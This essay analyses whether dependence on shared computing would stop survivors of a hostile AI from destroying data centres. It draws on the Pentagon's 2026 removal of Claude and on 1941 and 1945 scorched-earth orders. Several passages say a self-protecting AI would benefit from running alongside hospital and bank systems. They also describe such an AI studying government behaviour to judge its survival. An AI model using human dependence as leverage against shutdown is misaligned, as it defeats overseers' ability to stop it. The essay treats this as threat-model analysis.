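In logistics, AI forecasts demand and helps direct warehouse robots, but ordinary software keeps the basic records of what is where, and people can do even that work by hand for a while. In 2017, malware wiped out the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Maersk's chairman later said that staff working by hand handled about 80% of the usual volume during the ten days it took to rebuild them. They could do this because they knew how to do the work without computers. Companies that leave planning to AI for many years may have fewer people who know how.

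Telephone networks use AI to find faults and answer customers, but the equipment that connects calls follows fixed rules. That equipment can still fail badly. In September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian company Optus stopped hundreds of emergency calls from connecting, and people died during the outage.

As of late 2026, the services that keep people alive depend heavily on ordinary computing and much less on advanced AI, but that could change quickly. The UAE is building a huge AI campus with American companies, including Oracle. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the first phase will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. If those institutions came to rely on that connection, the UAE would have far more to lose from a strike on the campus than it did in 2026.

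### If survivors struck only the AI sites

If survivors destroyed every site that runs advanced AI and left all other computing alone, they would lose chatbots, translation, research tools and much of the help that programmers now get. Some companies would struggle to maintain AI-written software that no employee fully understood. This would be expensive, and over months it could cause failures in more important systems, but few people would die in the first weeks.

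Two losses could be more serious. The players in RAND's exercise wanted AI to defend against an AI's cyberattacks, and survivors without that defense might be easier to attack again. And if only an AI could design the treatment for a disease, as in the Sable story, destroying the AI would kill the patients. No common disease today needs a treatment that only an AI could design.

Under the break-even rule, the case for a strike depends heavily on what else the sites run. Suppose that losing sites that run only AI would kill 10,000 of 100 million survivors, and that the AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone if nobody strikes (both numbers are invented). The strike then saves lives on balance if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.007 percentage points. If the same sites also ran payments and hospital records, and losing them would kill a million people, the strike would have to lower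 the chance by more than about 0.7 points, a hundred times as much.

Even a 0.7-point threshold is low for a strike with any real prospect of working. But survivors could only roughly estimate all these numbers, and fear of losing the hospitals might deter them. If a site served only AI, a government could be very unsure of its estimates and still be confident that striking was right.

### When one building or company serves both

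Survivors might not be able to tell which sites run the AI. RUSI points out that armed forces cannot reliably work out who is using a large cloud data center. Providers don't publish lists of their customers or of where they keep each customer's data, and they can move work between buildings and countries. Most governments don't know in detail which of their own critical services depend on which data centers.

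Survivors could ask the cloud company's engineers, who would know far more, but they would have to reach the right ones after a catastrophe and trust records that the AI might have altered. If they could do neither, they would have to treat every large data center as one they might have to destroy but might also need to recover.

Even good information would not help much if the AI and the hospital records were in the same building. In Daejeon, the fire directly damaged about 15% of the systems, but the other 85% also stopped. Destroying one hall of AI chips could likewise stop the systems around it.

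Separate buildings solve only part of the problem, because a provider's sites share login systems, networks and staff. In October 2025, a fault in AWS's Virginia region disrupted services around the world, including banks in Britain. If survivors had to shut down a whole provider to stop an AI from moving among its sites, they would also lose the services its ordinary customers run.

RUSI explains that a data center serving only civilians is legally protected in war. A military may attack one that serves both civilians and armed forces, but only if the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm, including outages and lost data. A government that believed humanity's survival was at stake would probably judge the benefit large enough, so legal review would be unlikely to delay an attack for long.

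An AI trying to protect itself would therefore have a good reason to run in the same data centers as the computer systems of hospitals and banks. It might not have to arrange this, because companies already run different customers' work together to save money.

### Placing AI away from everything else

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how a state could stop a rival's dangerous AI project. The methods range from spying and covert sabotage to cyberattacks on power or cooling and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centers. To limit the harm, the paper recommends building large AI data centers in remote areas. It compares this to the Cold War practice of putting missile silos far from major cities to keep the cities out of the line of fire. It also recommends that governments distinguish projects that threaten other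 states from data centers that only run AI services for consumers, to avoid attacking the latter.

Building a data center far from cities protects people from an explosion there, but not from losing the services it runs. The Daejeon fire caused no significant casualties but stopped hundreds of public systems. If a data center in an empty desert held a country's hospital records, losing it would harm patients as much as losing one downtown.

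Separating data centers by use would make a strike less harmful. Sites that ran advanced AI would run nothing else, and banks, hospitals and telephone companies would keep their ordinary software in other buildings with their own login systems and networks. If the AI sites also had their own power plants, survivors could disable a site without blacking out the towns around it. The strike would then cause close to the 10,000 deaths in the example above instead of the million. An AI that understood this would have to consider a strike more likely, so separation might also help deter an attack.

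Separating AI from other computing would be expensive because companies save money by sharing spare capacity. It could also slow responses for a bank that wants an AI model close to its data. Even on separate servers, a service may still depend on AI. If a hospital's records program sends every entry to an AI model in another state, the program may stop working when the model does. Hospitals could check for this by switching the AI off for a day during normal times and seeing what else stops.

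The UAE planned to build a 10-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi, but officials began reviewing the plan soon after the Iranian attacks. Four of the six people who spoke to Reuters said the campus will now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Officials are also considering adding air defenses and building some of the sites underground. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going ahead as planned. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that highly sensitive data, including military information, might be stored underground or inside mountains.

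Spreading out and burying data centers would make them harder for Iran to destroy, but also harder for survivors to destroy if an AI were running in them. Survivors who destroyed a bunker would also lose any government records stored there with the AI. The UAE could still send someone in to turn off the power, as its firefighters did in March, if it controlled the building and knew which one to enter. A foreign government would have to bomb the data centers instead, and spreading them out would give it more sites to hit.

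## The Pentagon's delay in removing Claude in 2026

The services that stopped in the Gulf and in Daejeon ran mostly on ordinary software. In 2026 the US Defense Department, or Pentagon, had to give up an advanced AI model, Anthropic's Claude, after declaring it a risk to national security. The department took about seven months to stop using it.

A defender of the dependence argument could cite the delay as a real example, since a government kept running a system it had called dangerous when stopping at once would have disrupted its work. The strength of the example depends on what the Pentagon feared and why the removal took so long.

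### The dispute and the order

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's security checks for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, then insisted in September 2025 on having the model for "all lawful uses," according to an Anthropic court filing summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

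The Pentagon answered that the law already forbids the first and its own policies restrict the second, so it did not need to promise a company anything. It also objected to a supplier putting itself "into the chain of command," a senior official told CBS News (*Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said he had offered to acknowledge the existing rules in writing. Anthropic said the offer came with legal language that would have let the military disregard those rules.

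Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said Michael's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data. If true, this would help explain why the talks failed.

On Friday, February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote in a post (quoted in ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and two unnamed sources told CBS News that the U.S. military used Claude in the strikes.

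Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems, and the government had never applied it to an American company. The Pentagon confirmed on March 5 that it had formally notified Anthropic and that the label took effect immediately (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*).

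A Pentagon memo dated the next day gave commanders and contractors 180 days to remove the company's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the memo allowed exemptions only for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative." This is a small-scale example of the dependence argument, because the military could keep using a system it considered risky for critical work if it had no substitute.

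### From March to October

On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). His statement is stronger evidence than the anonymous reports because he spoke on the record and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

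In June the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The president's six-month period ended on August 27, and the memo's 180-day period ended on September 2. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying the transition had "been great."

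On October 5, the Pentagon told the BBC, in response to a question, that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products." The statement came more than a month after the deadline. The BBC, whose report appears in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, found no clear reason for the delay.

Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran. They said Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, which the data company Palantir runs. Michael had said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago." Either one of these accounts is wrong, or Michael and the sources were talking about different parts of Maven.

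Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, later said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Claude and that the change had not hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). He would be unlikely to say otherwise, because his company sells Maven.

The Pentagon may have continued to use Claude for some purposes after October. When CNBC asked Michael on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities." This answer is narrower than the October statement and does not rule out other uses. The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an article on a partisan website.

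The public record shows that the military was still using Claude well after calling it a risk, and that it missed its own deadline. What Claude did in the war is much less certain. The BBC's sources say it helped identify possible targets, but no named official has described that work in any of these reports.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged each label in a separate court. On August 27, the day the president's six months ran out, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the labels. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, violating the company's right to free speech. The other label remained in force, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude.

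On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second label by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the military considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. But the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

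The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case.

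The majority's reasoning shows that the government feared a supplier might withhold something the military had come to need. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was therefore a large part of what made Claude a risk, and a reason to remove it.

Michael says much the same. He told reporters in September that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model," because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. His solution was to have several models. Governments that rely on Taiwan's chip factories have similarly paid for factories elsewhere. If an AI counted on people's dependence to protect it, they might notice that dependence and start to reduce it.

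### Why replacing Claude was slow

Most of the delay came from security approvals, other software that relied on Claude, and the people who used it, rather than from installing a different model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models."

Claude had been the only advanced model on the Pentagon's classified networks. That week xAI became the second company approved for classified use, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the order. But each new system needed security reviews before anyone could use it for classified work. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months."

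Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months (Military Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). If Michael's figure is right, about 90% of the classified work had moved in just over six months. This is encouraging for anyone who has to replace an AI quickly, since people inside an organization may overestimate how long they will need the old system.

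Maven was harder to change than a chatbot. Its developers had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to build many of its prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks), two people told Reuters in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. After the drone strikes in the Gulf, Careem could run the same programs elsewhere, but replacing Claude means using a different model, and instructions that work well with one model may fail with another.

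The Pentagon was also becoming more committed to Maven. In late March, Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) described a decision to make Maven a permanent program across the military while the system still relied on Claude to analyze data.

The staff also had to adjust. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check, and Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Switching models during a war is therefore risky, even if the new model is just as good on average.

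But some of the delay had little to do with need. Unnamed staff and contractors told Reuters they thought Claude was better than its rivals, and a Pentagon technologist said some people were "slow-rolling" its replacement. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. An official who expects the ban to be lifted has good reason to wait, even if the office could manage without the model.

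Other users had little trouble. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. An investor in military technology said ten of his firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

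### Was Claude indispensable?

The Pentagon could do much of Claude's work without it. One Pentagon official told Reuters that staff were already doing some of that work, such as searching large data sets, by hand in Microsoft Excel, though more slowly.

Another US official told DefenseScoop, which published Vincent's article, that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which could not then run agents or connect to an inbox, so the gap was partly due to the platform's limits. Even if the estimate is accurate, the official could still do the work without Claude, though it would take about twelve times as long.

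Claude's speed could make it indispensable in a fast-moving war. If analysts need to find a missile launcher before it moves, an answer four hours later may be useless. The BBC's sources considered Claude a critical tool for sorting through large amounts of information, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not want troops to lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations." Kahn told Scientific American that Claude had no connection to weapons and could not fire anything. Without it, commanders would have had slower and perhaps worse information, but they could still have fought.

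The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models, much as the South Korean disease agency replaced a lost government data center with commercial ones. If survivors distrusted every advanced model after an attack, they could not switch models as the Pentagon did, and many would have to go back to Excel. The Pentagon's seven months are therefore a poor guide to how long survivors would need to learn to work without AI.

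### How far the comparison holds

The main weakness of the comparison is that the Pentagon faced a smaller danger than survivors of an AI attack would. The March memo warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter," but the dispute was about what Anthropic would let the Pentagon do with Claude, and nobody had accused Claude of attacking anyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping an AI tool carries a 1% chance each month of a failure that kills 100 people. Keeping it for seven months would then cause about 7 expected deaths. If removing it overnight during a war would cause 50 deaths, and removing it gradually would cause none beyond those 7, gradual removal is clearly better.

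Suppose instead that the 1% is the monthly chance that an AI kills all 100 million survivors. Over seven months, the cumulative chance is about 6.8%, which means 6.8 million expected deaths. Suppose also that a gradual removal would kill no one but take seven months to end the danger, while an immediate shutdown would end it at once. The shutdown is then better unless it would kill more than 6.8 million people. A delay that makes sense for a government in a contract dispute could therefore be disastrous for survivors of an AI attack.

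The Pentagon also acted as though it understood this. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* says the memo gave priority to removing Claude from highly sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. Officials put first the systems where a failure could do the most harm. They might have left those systems until last if they had only been protecting the services they most needed to keep running.

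The Pentagon also did not have to fear how Claude would respond to the order. Anthropic sued, but it promised a smooth transition, and the military could keep using the model in the meantime. If survivors of an AI attack announced that they would remove a hostile AI over six months, it might attack again in that time or stop working when they most needed it. They would therefore have good reason to switch it off first and look for a replacement afterward.

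The Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude because it wanted to be about as capable afterward as before. If officials had cared only about getting rid of Claude, they could have disconnected it much sooner and accepted the disruption. Survivors who thought their lives were at stake might do that, and they would be unlikely to insist on a year of security reviews for whatever replaced it.

Still, the case does support one part of the dependence argument. The president issued an absolute order, and people lower down found reasons to delay carrying it out. After a much worse event, some hospital administrators and military analysts would surely keep using a system that helped them, especially if they doubted that it was responsible for the attack. Isolating the system could then be slow if it relied on thousands of users disconnecting their own software. Their reluctance would do little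 to prevent a strike on the data center or a power cut there, which need the cooperation of far fewer people.

An AI that studied the episode to predict how governments behave would find mixed evidence. Officials may keep using something for months after calling it a catastrophic risk, so their language is a poor guide to their actions. But they also began removing a tool that many of their own staff preferred, during a war, over a mostly hypothetical danger. The AI could not safely conclude from the episode that officials would spare an AI that had already killed millions of people.

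### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. This seems at first like a closer comparison, because the company was switching off some of its own AI.

Whether customers lost anything matters for the dependence argument. Inference, which customers pay for, means running a model after its training, and tool use means letting the model act through other software, such as a web browser. If the pause applied to customers, a business could have lost the AI agent that handles its orders, but if it applied only inside OpenAI, it interrupted little beyond the company's own research.

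In the second case, the pause did not test dependence, because nobody outside the company had to go without something they needed. If some customers lost their agents, the pause would be weak evidence against the dependence argument, because a company would have withdrawn a service that people relied on.

OpenAI had an easier job than the Pentagon because it controlled the models it was pausing. Once a model is part of a system like Maven, many more people have to agree to do without it, and some of them will be in the middle of using it.

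## Orders to destroy one's own infrastructure in 1941 and 1945

The Pentagon gave up Claude slowly, though its staff could do much of the work without it. Governments have sometimes ordered people to give up much more, by destroying their own infrastructure so that an enemy cannot use it. This is called scorched earth, and the people who lose the bridges, grain and power stations often have to go on living in the area.

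The Soviet government ordered the destruction of its own country's infrastructure in 1941, and the German government did the same in 1945. Soviet soldiers and officials largely obeyed, while German officials, managers and officers protected most of the factories and power stations they were supposed to wreck. Both populations badly needed the infrastructure, so dependence on it cannot alone explain the difference.

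### Stalin's broadcast

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941. Eleven days later, Stalin (1941), in *Radio Broadcast*, admitted that German troops had taken Lithuania, much of Latvia, and parts of Belarus and Ukraine. He told the Red Army, wherever it had to retreat, to leave the enemy no engines, railway trucks, grain or fuel. Farmers were to drive away their cattle and hand over their grain for transport to the rear, according to the text in Spartacus Educational's *Scorched Earth*. The rest of the instruction was to destroy everything valuable during the withdrawal, according to a summary in a July 4 newspaper report now in the National Library of New Zealand.

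People were therefore supposed to move what they could and destroy only what was left. The government had already set up a council to evacuate industry, and by its own count it moved about 1,500 factories east between July and November 1941, mostly to the Volga, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. Many workers traveled with their machines. The evacuated factories gave the Soviet state a substitute for part of what it was giving up, but they did not heat the homes or replace the grain of families who stayed behind in Ukraine.

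### The Dnieper dam

Engelsberg Ideas' *The mighty Dnieper's war stories* describes the Dnieper Hydroelectric Station, at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, as a celebrated symbol of Soviet modernity that was briefly the largest hydropower station in the world. In mid-August 1941, two German tank divisions were approaching the city. On August 17, Stalin signed a secret order to destroy the station's equipment and blow up the dam, according to the Museum of Jewish Memory and Holocaust in Ukraine's *The Dnipro Hydroelectric Power Plant was blown up by Soviet troops*.

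Aircraft had brought more than 20 tons of explosives from Moscow, and two army engineers were in charge, according to Babel's *In 1941 USSR blew up the Dnipro HPP dam*. They were to set off the charges only in "extreme necessity." Historians disagree about whether Stalin or Semyon Budyonny, the commander in the region, decided to set them off. The charges exploded on the evening of August 18.

Keeping electricity from the Germans was only one of the Soviet reasons for demolishing the Dnieper dam. Time's *World War*, which reported the demolition before anyone had confirmed it, noted that the road along the top of the dam was one of the best bridges over the river, and that a flood would make the river harder to cross. Mikhail Pervukhin, who was in charge of Soviet power stations, said the flood was meant as a weapon against the approaching Germans, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The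 loss of the dam also helped save the city's large steelworks, which crews took apart and shipped east while Soviet troops held the east bank until early October.

The water flooded villages downstream and killed Red Army soldiers who were crossing the river. Nobody had warned them. The Soviet government published no death toll. RFE/RL reports that most historians estimate 20,000 to 100,000 deaths, based on how many people lived in the flooded areas. That method is crude because many residents of a flooded area survive, and other estimates are as low as a few thousand.

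Even 100,000 deaths would have been about 0.05% of the Soviet population of some 196 million, a smaller share than Puerto Rico lost after Hurricane Maria. But nearly all the dead came from one valley, and the people who ordered and carried out the demolition did not live there.

The American journalist H. R. Knickerbocker wrote that year that Soviet citizens had almost worshipped the dam, and that its destruction showed a stronger will to resist than outsiders had imagined. He and others had assumed that people would not destroy something they valued so much. An AI could make the same mistake if it expected survivors to spare their power grid because they valued it.

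The Germans repaired the station and then attacked it themselves when they retreated in 1943, according to World's Water's *Soviet dam targeted during World War II by Soviets and Germans*. The station did not produce electricity again until 1947.

### Why people obeyed in 1941

Stalin told his listeners that the Germans meant to enslave them and that the war was a matter of life and death. This propaganda was roughly true. German officials planning the invasion had accepted in May 1941 that many millions of people would starve when the army took Soviet food. By early 1942, about two million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German captivity.

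People who believed this had little reason to spare anything. Whatever the Germans captured would help them reach the next town. Grain left in a barn would feed their soldiers, and a working power station would run their repair shops. A village that expected to lose its grain anyway also lost much less by burning it than one that expected to keep it.

Fear of their own government also made people obey. In August 1941, Stalin ordered that officers who surrendered be treated as deserters and their families arrested. Some people obeyed without sharing his view of the Germans. In territories the Soviet Union had annexed a year or two earlier, many at first welcomed the invaders.

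Some workers also resisted openly. In October 1941, textile workers in Ivanovo, northeast of Moscow, rioted when they found managers dismantling the looms. The workers expected to be left behind without work or food. Ivanovo was still deep in Soviet territory, so losing their jobs probably seemed more certain to them than a German occupation.

It is hard to tell how thoroughly ordinary people carried out the policy. *Soviet Tactics*, a London report of July 20, 1941, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, claims that they did so "with devastating results," but it relies partly on Moscow radio, which had strong reason to exaggerate. In a proclamation also reported in Papers Past, Budyonny urged people already living under German occupation to carry out the policy fully. This was a harsh demand, since they would have to live with the damage, and the report does not indicate how many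 complied.

### Hitler's order of March 19, 1945

By March 1945, Allied armies had entered Germany from the east and west. On March 18, Albert Speer, the minister of armaments, gave Hitler a memorandum predicting that the economy would collapse in four to eight weeks. He argued that Germans had no right to destroy things the nation would need to survive, and that nobody should be allowed to destroy power stations, coal mines, factories or railways if the fighting moved further into Germany. He also warned that blowing up bridges on the planned scale would damage transport more than the recent air raids had. Speer read parts of the memorandum aloud at his trial, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946).

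Hitler ordered the opposite the next day. *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)* (1945) required Germans to destroy all transport, communications, industry and supply installations that the enemy might use, "either now or later." The army was to destroy military targets, including transport and communications. The Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional leaders, were to destroy industry and supplies with the army's help. Further orders covered locomotives and ships, and the forced evacuation of millions of people on foot, which Speer thought would cause a famine.

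The order gives a military reason, but Speer's letter to Hitler of March 29 gives another. Speer wrote that Hitler had told him that if the war was lost the nation would be lost too, that there was no need to consider what people required for even a primitive existence, and that the survivors would be the inferior ones anyway. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* quotes similar words from Gitta Sereny's biography of Speer. Mahnmal Koblenz (2020), a German memorial project, notes that Speer's letter is the only record of this conversation.

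Historians have mostly accepted that Hitler's purpose was not only military. In its introduction to the two documents by Hitler and Speer, the German Historical Institute concludes that Hitler wanted to punish the German people for their defeat. In the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's "Nero Order" of 19 March 1945* (2025), Schlie, a historian there, attributes the order to fanaticism, a loss of touch with reality, and Hitler's habit of treating his own fate as the nation's.

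If Speer reported him accurately, Hitler wanted the infrastructure destroyed even though he knew people needed it. Such a leader would ignore the break-even rule, and the infrastructure would survive only if people disobeyed his orders.

### Stopping a factory without wrecking it

Before March 1945, Germany had a milder policy, which officials called paralysis, for industry in areas it was about to lose. Staff removed small, hard-to-replace parts, such as electrical components, and hid them or took them on the retreat. The enemy would capture a factory that could not run, but anyone who later had the parts could restart it.

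In 1944, Speer had won Hitler's approval for paralyzing installations instead of destroying them. He argued that if Germany was going to recapture the territory, as Hitler insisted, it would want working factories there. This was difficult for Hitler to reject, because an official who proposed paralysis could claim to be more confident of victory than one who proposed demolition. Hitler rejected the argument in the March 1945 order, where he called it a mistake to think that "only temporarily paralyzed" installations would be useful after a recapture.

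Paralyzing a machine by removing parts resembles the isolation that the players in RAND's exercise wanted for data centers, since both stop the machine and keep it repairable. Removing parts has an advantage over switching the machine off because nobody can undo it remotely. But it works only as long as the people who know where the parts are survive and the enemy cannot make replacements.

### The amended order and those who disobeyed

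Hitler summoned Speer on March 29 and demanded that he say the war was not lost. Speer told the Nuremberg court that he refused, that Hitler gave him a day to think, and that he wrote Hitler a letter, which Hitler would not accept. Speer then promised Hitler his loyalty, and Hitler put him back in charge of the demolitions.

The amended order of March 30 again allowed most industry to be paralyzed rather than destroyed. Only especially important plants, such as munitions works, faced complete destruction, and Speer would choose them. Speer reissued his old instructions protecting industry the same day. He testified that he did not show them to Hitler. Hitler softened the order again on April 7, according to Mahnmal Koblenz.

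According to his testimony in the Nuremberg Trials Project, Speer had already stopped the production of industrial explosives in February. He now had the remaining stocks in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, thrown down mine shafts, and gave submachine guns to important plants so that staff could fight off demolition squads. People at many levels helped him. A senior party official held up evacuation orders on their way to the Gauleiters, and the head of military communications stopped demolitions of postal and radio equipment on April 3. Two days later, Speer issued six orders in a general's name, without authority, to save important railway lines.

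The industrialists Albert Vögler and Walter Rohland, who ran the emergency staff for arms production in the Ruhr, also argued with local commanders about whether to blow up one of the region's most important bridges. The two sides never settled the question, but they agreed to leave the power, water and gas lines intact. American troops arrived before anything worse happened.

Mahnmal Koblenz says that hardly anyone carried out Hitler's March 19 order around Koblenz or in most of the rest of Germany. That seems right for industry, but it greatly understates the destruction of bridges. Speer told the court that the orders to demolish bridges had stayed in force and that anyone could see the results across Germany, Austria and Poland. Some infrastructure also survived because there was little time to destroy it, since American troops took Koblenz the same week Hitler signed the order and Germany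 surrendered only 50 days after he signed it.

### How far to trust Speer

Much of this story comes from Speer, who was on trial for his life and had good reason to present himself as the minister who saved Germany's factories. Doing so probably helped him. The judges mentioned his resistance to the demolitions in his favor and gave him 20 years, while they sentenced several other defendants to death.

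Historians have since corrected Speer's account on important points. *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (Schwendemann, 2003) drew attention to a forgotten second memorandum that Speer addressed to Hitler on March 18. In it, he proposed gathering every available soldier along the two rivers for a determined defense, hoping that holding on for a few weeks might win the enemy's respect. He wanted to save industry, but he was also willing to prolong a war in which about 1.4 million German soldiers died in the first five months of 1945.

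Speer also defied Hitler less firmly in person than he claimed. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, recorded in his diary that Speer had given in. No reliable record of the meeting exists, so Speer may have said what Hitler wanted to hear and then done as he liked.

The broader pattern doesn't depend on Speer's honesty, because his instructions of March 30 survive and most of the factories were standing when Allied troops reached them. In one respect he also played down his own importance, testifying that after January 1945 almost any reasonable measure could be carried out against official policy because sensible people were glad to have someone take responsibility for it. If that's true, many of them might have spared the factories even without him.

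### What people expected if they spared it

German officials and managers in the west expected to survive the war. They expected foreign occupation, hunger and perhaps prison, but they also expected the country to need coal, bridges and electricity. Some had begun planning for life after the war. Herbert Backe, who had planned the starvation of Soviet civilians in 1941, was trying to fill Berlin's granaries so the city could eat until the next harvest. Hans Kehrl, a senior official in Speer's ministry, worked with him on making farm equipment.

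Germans facing a Soviet occupation were more afraid than those facing the Western Allies. Kehrl sent his wife and young daughter west, out of reach of the Red Army. If the expected treatment of civilians decided how much Germans destroyed, they should have destroyed more in the east. Nobody seems to have compared the two fronts carefully enough to say whether they did.

Soviet citizens in 1941 had much less reason than Germans in 1945 to think that sparing a power station would help them. The people ordered to destroy infrastructure tried to save it when they expected to live and use it, and were more willing to destroy it when they expected the enemy to take it and kill or enslave them.

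Hopelessness could instead explain why Germans held back in 1945. In 1941, wrecking a railway might slow the German advance and help win the war. By March 1945, Speer and most industrialists knew that the war was lost, so blowing up a factory would have achieved nothing even if they had expected the occupiers to treat them brutally. Because Germany was losing and its people also expected to survive, we can't tell from the 1945 case which explanation is right. Survivors of an AI attack might hold back because they thought the AI would let them live or because they thought a strike could not stop it.

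Another difference is that the Germans were willing to wreck infrastructure that other people needed. When the German army retreated through Ukraine in 1943, it attacked the Dnieper station, and many of the German officials who later protected the Ruhr never objected. Like the coalition that bombed Iraq's grid in 1991, the Germans were attacking infrastructure they did not depend on.

### Whether people could refuse

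Germans who expected to survive the war could save their factories only because they were able to disobey the order to destroy them. In 1941 the Soviet government was losing territory but still had firm control of its officials, and it sent its own team to destroy the dam in Zaporizhzhia, so it didn't need any plant manager there to agree. By the spring of 1945, the German government was falling apart, and Hitler had given the job of destroying industry to regional party leaders, who needed explosives, workers and local help.

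Bridges were easier to destroy because army engineers had already prepared many of them for demolition, and a few soldiers could set off the charges. Refusing was also more dangerous. After American troops captured the bridge at Remagen intact on March 7, a German court-martial condemned five officers to death, and firing squads shot four of them, though Speer gave the number as eight. Hitler had the sentences announced in the armed forces bulletin as a warning.

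People were still arguing about Remagen in 1955, according to an article that year in the German journal Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte. One of the judges said the officers had deserved to die, while others thought some of them had saved the bridge out of patriotism. More likely, the charges failed to bring it down. The officers' intentions mattered little to anyone deciding a week later whether to blow up the next bridge.

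The ability to refuse may therefore explain why so many German bridges were blown up while so many factories survived, even though people at both expected the same occupation. But a bridge was also more useful to an advancing army. American tanks could cross it within the hour, whereas a steelworks without coal would not help the Americans for months, so an officer could reasonably blow up the bridge and spare the steelworks.

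### Survivors of an AI attack

Survivors convinced that the AI meant to kill them would be in much the same position as the Soviets in 1941. They would have no use for a working grid if they expected to be dead within the year, and leaving it running would help the AI. Survivors who expected to live under the AI, perhaps badly but with electricity and food, would be more like the managers in the Ruhr.

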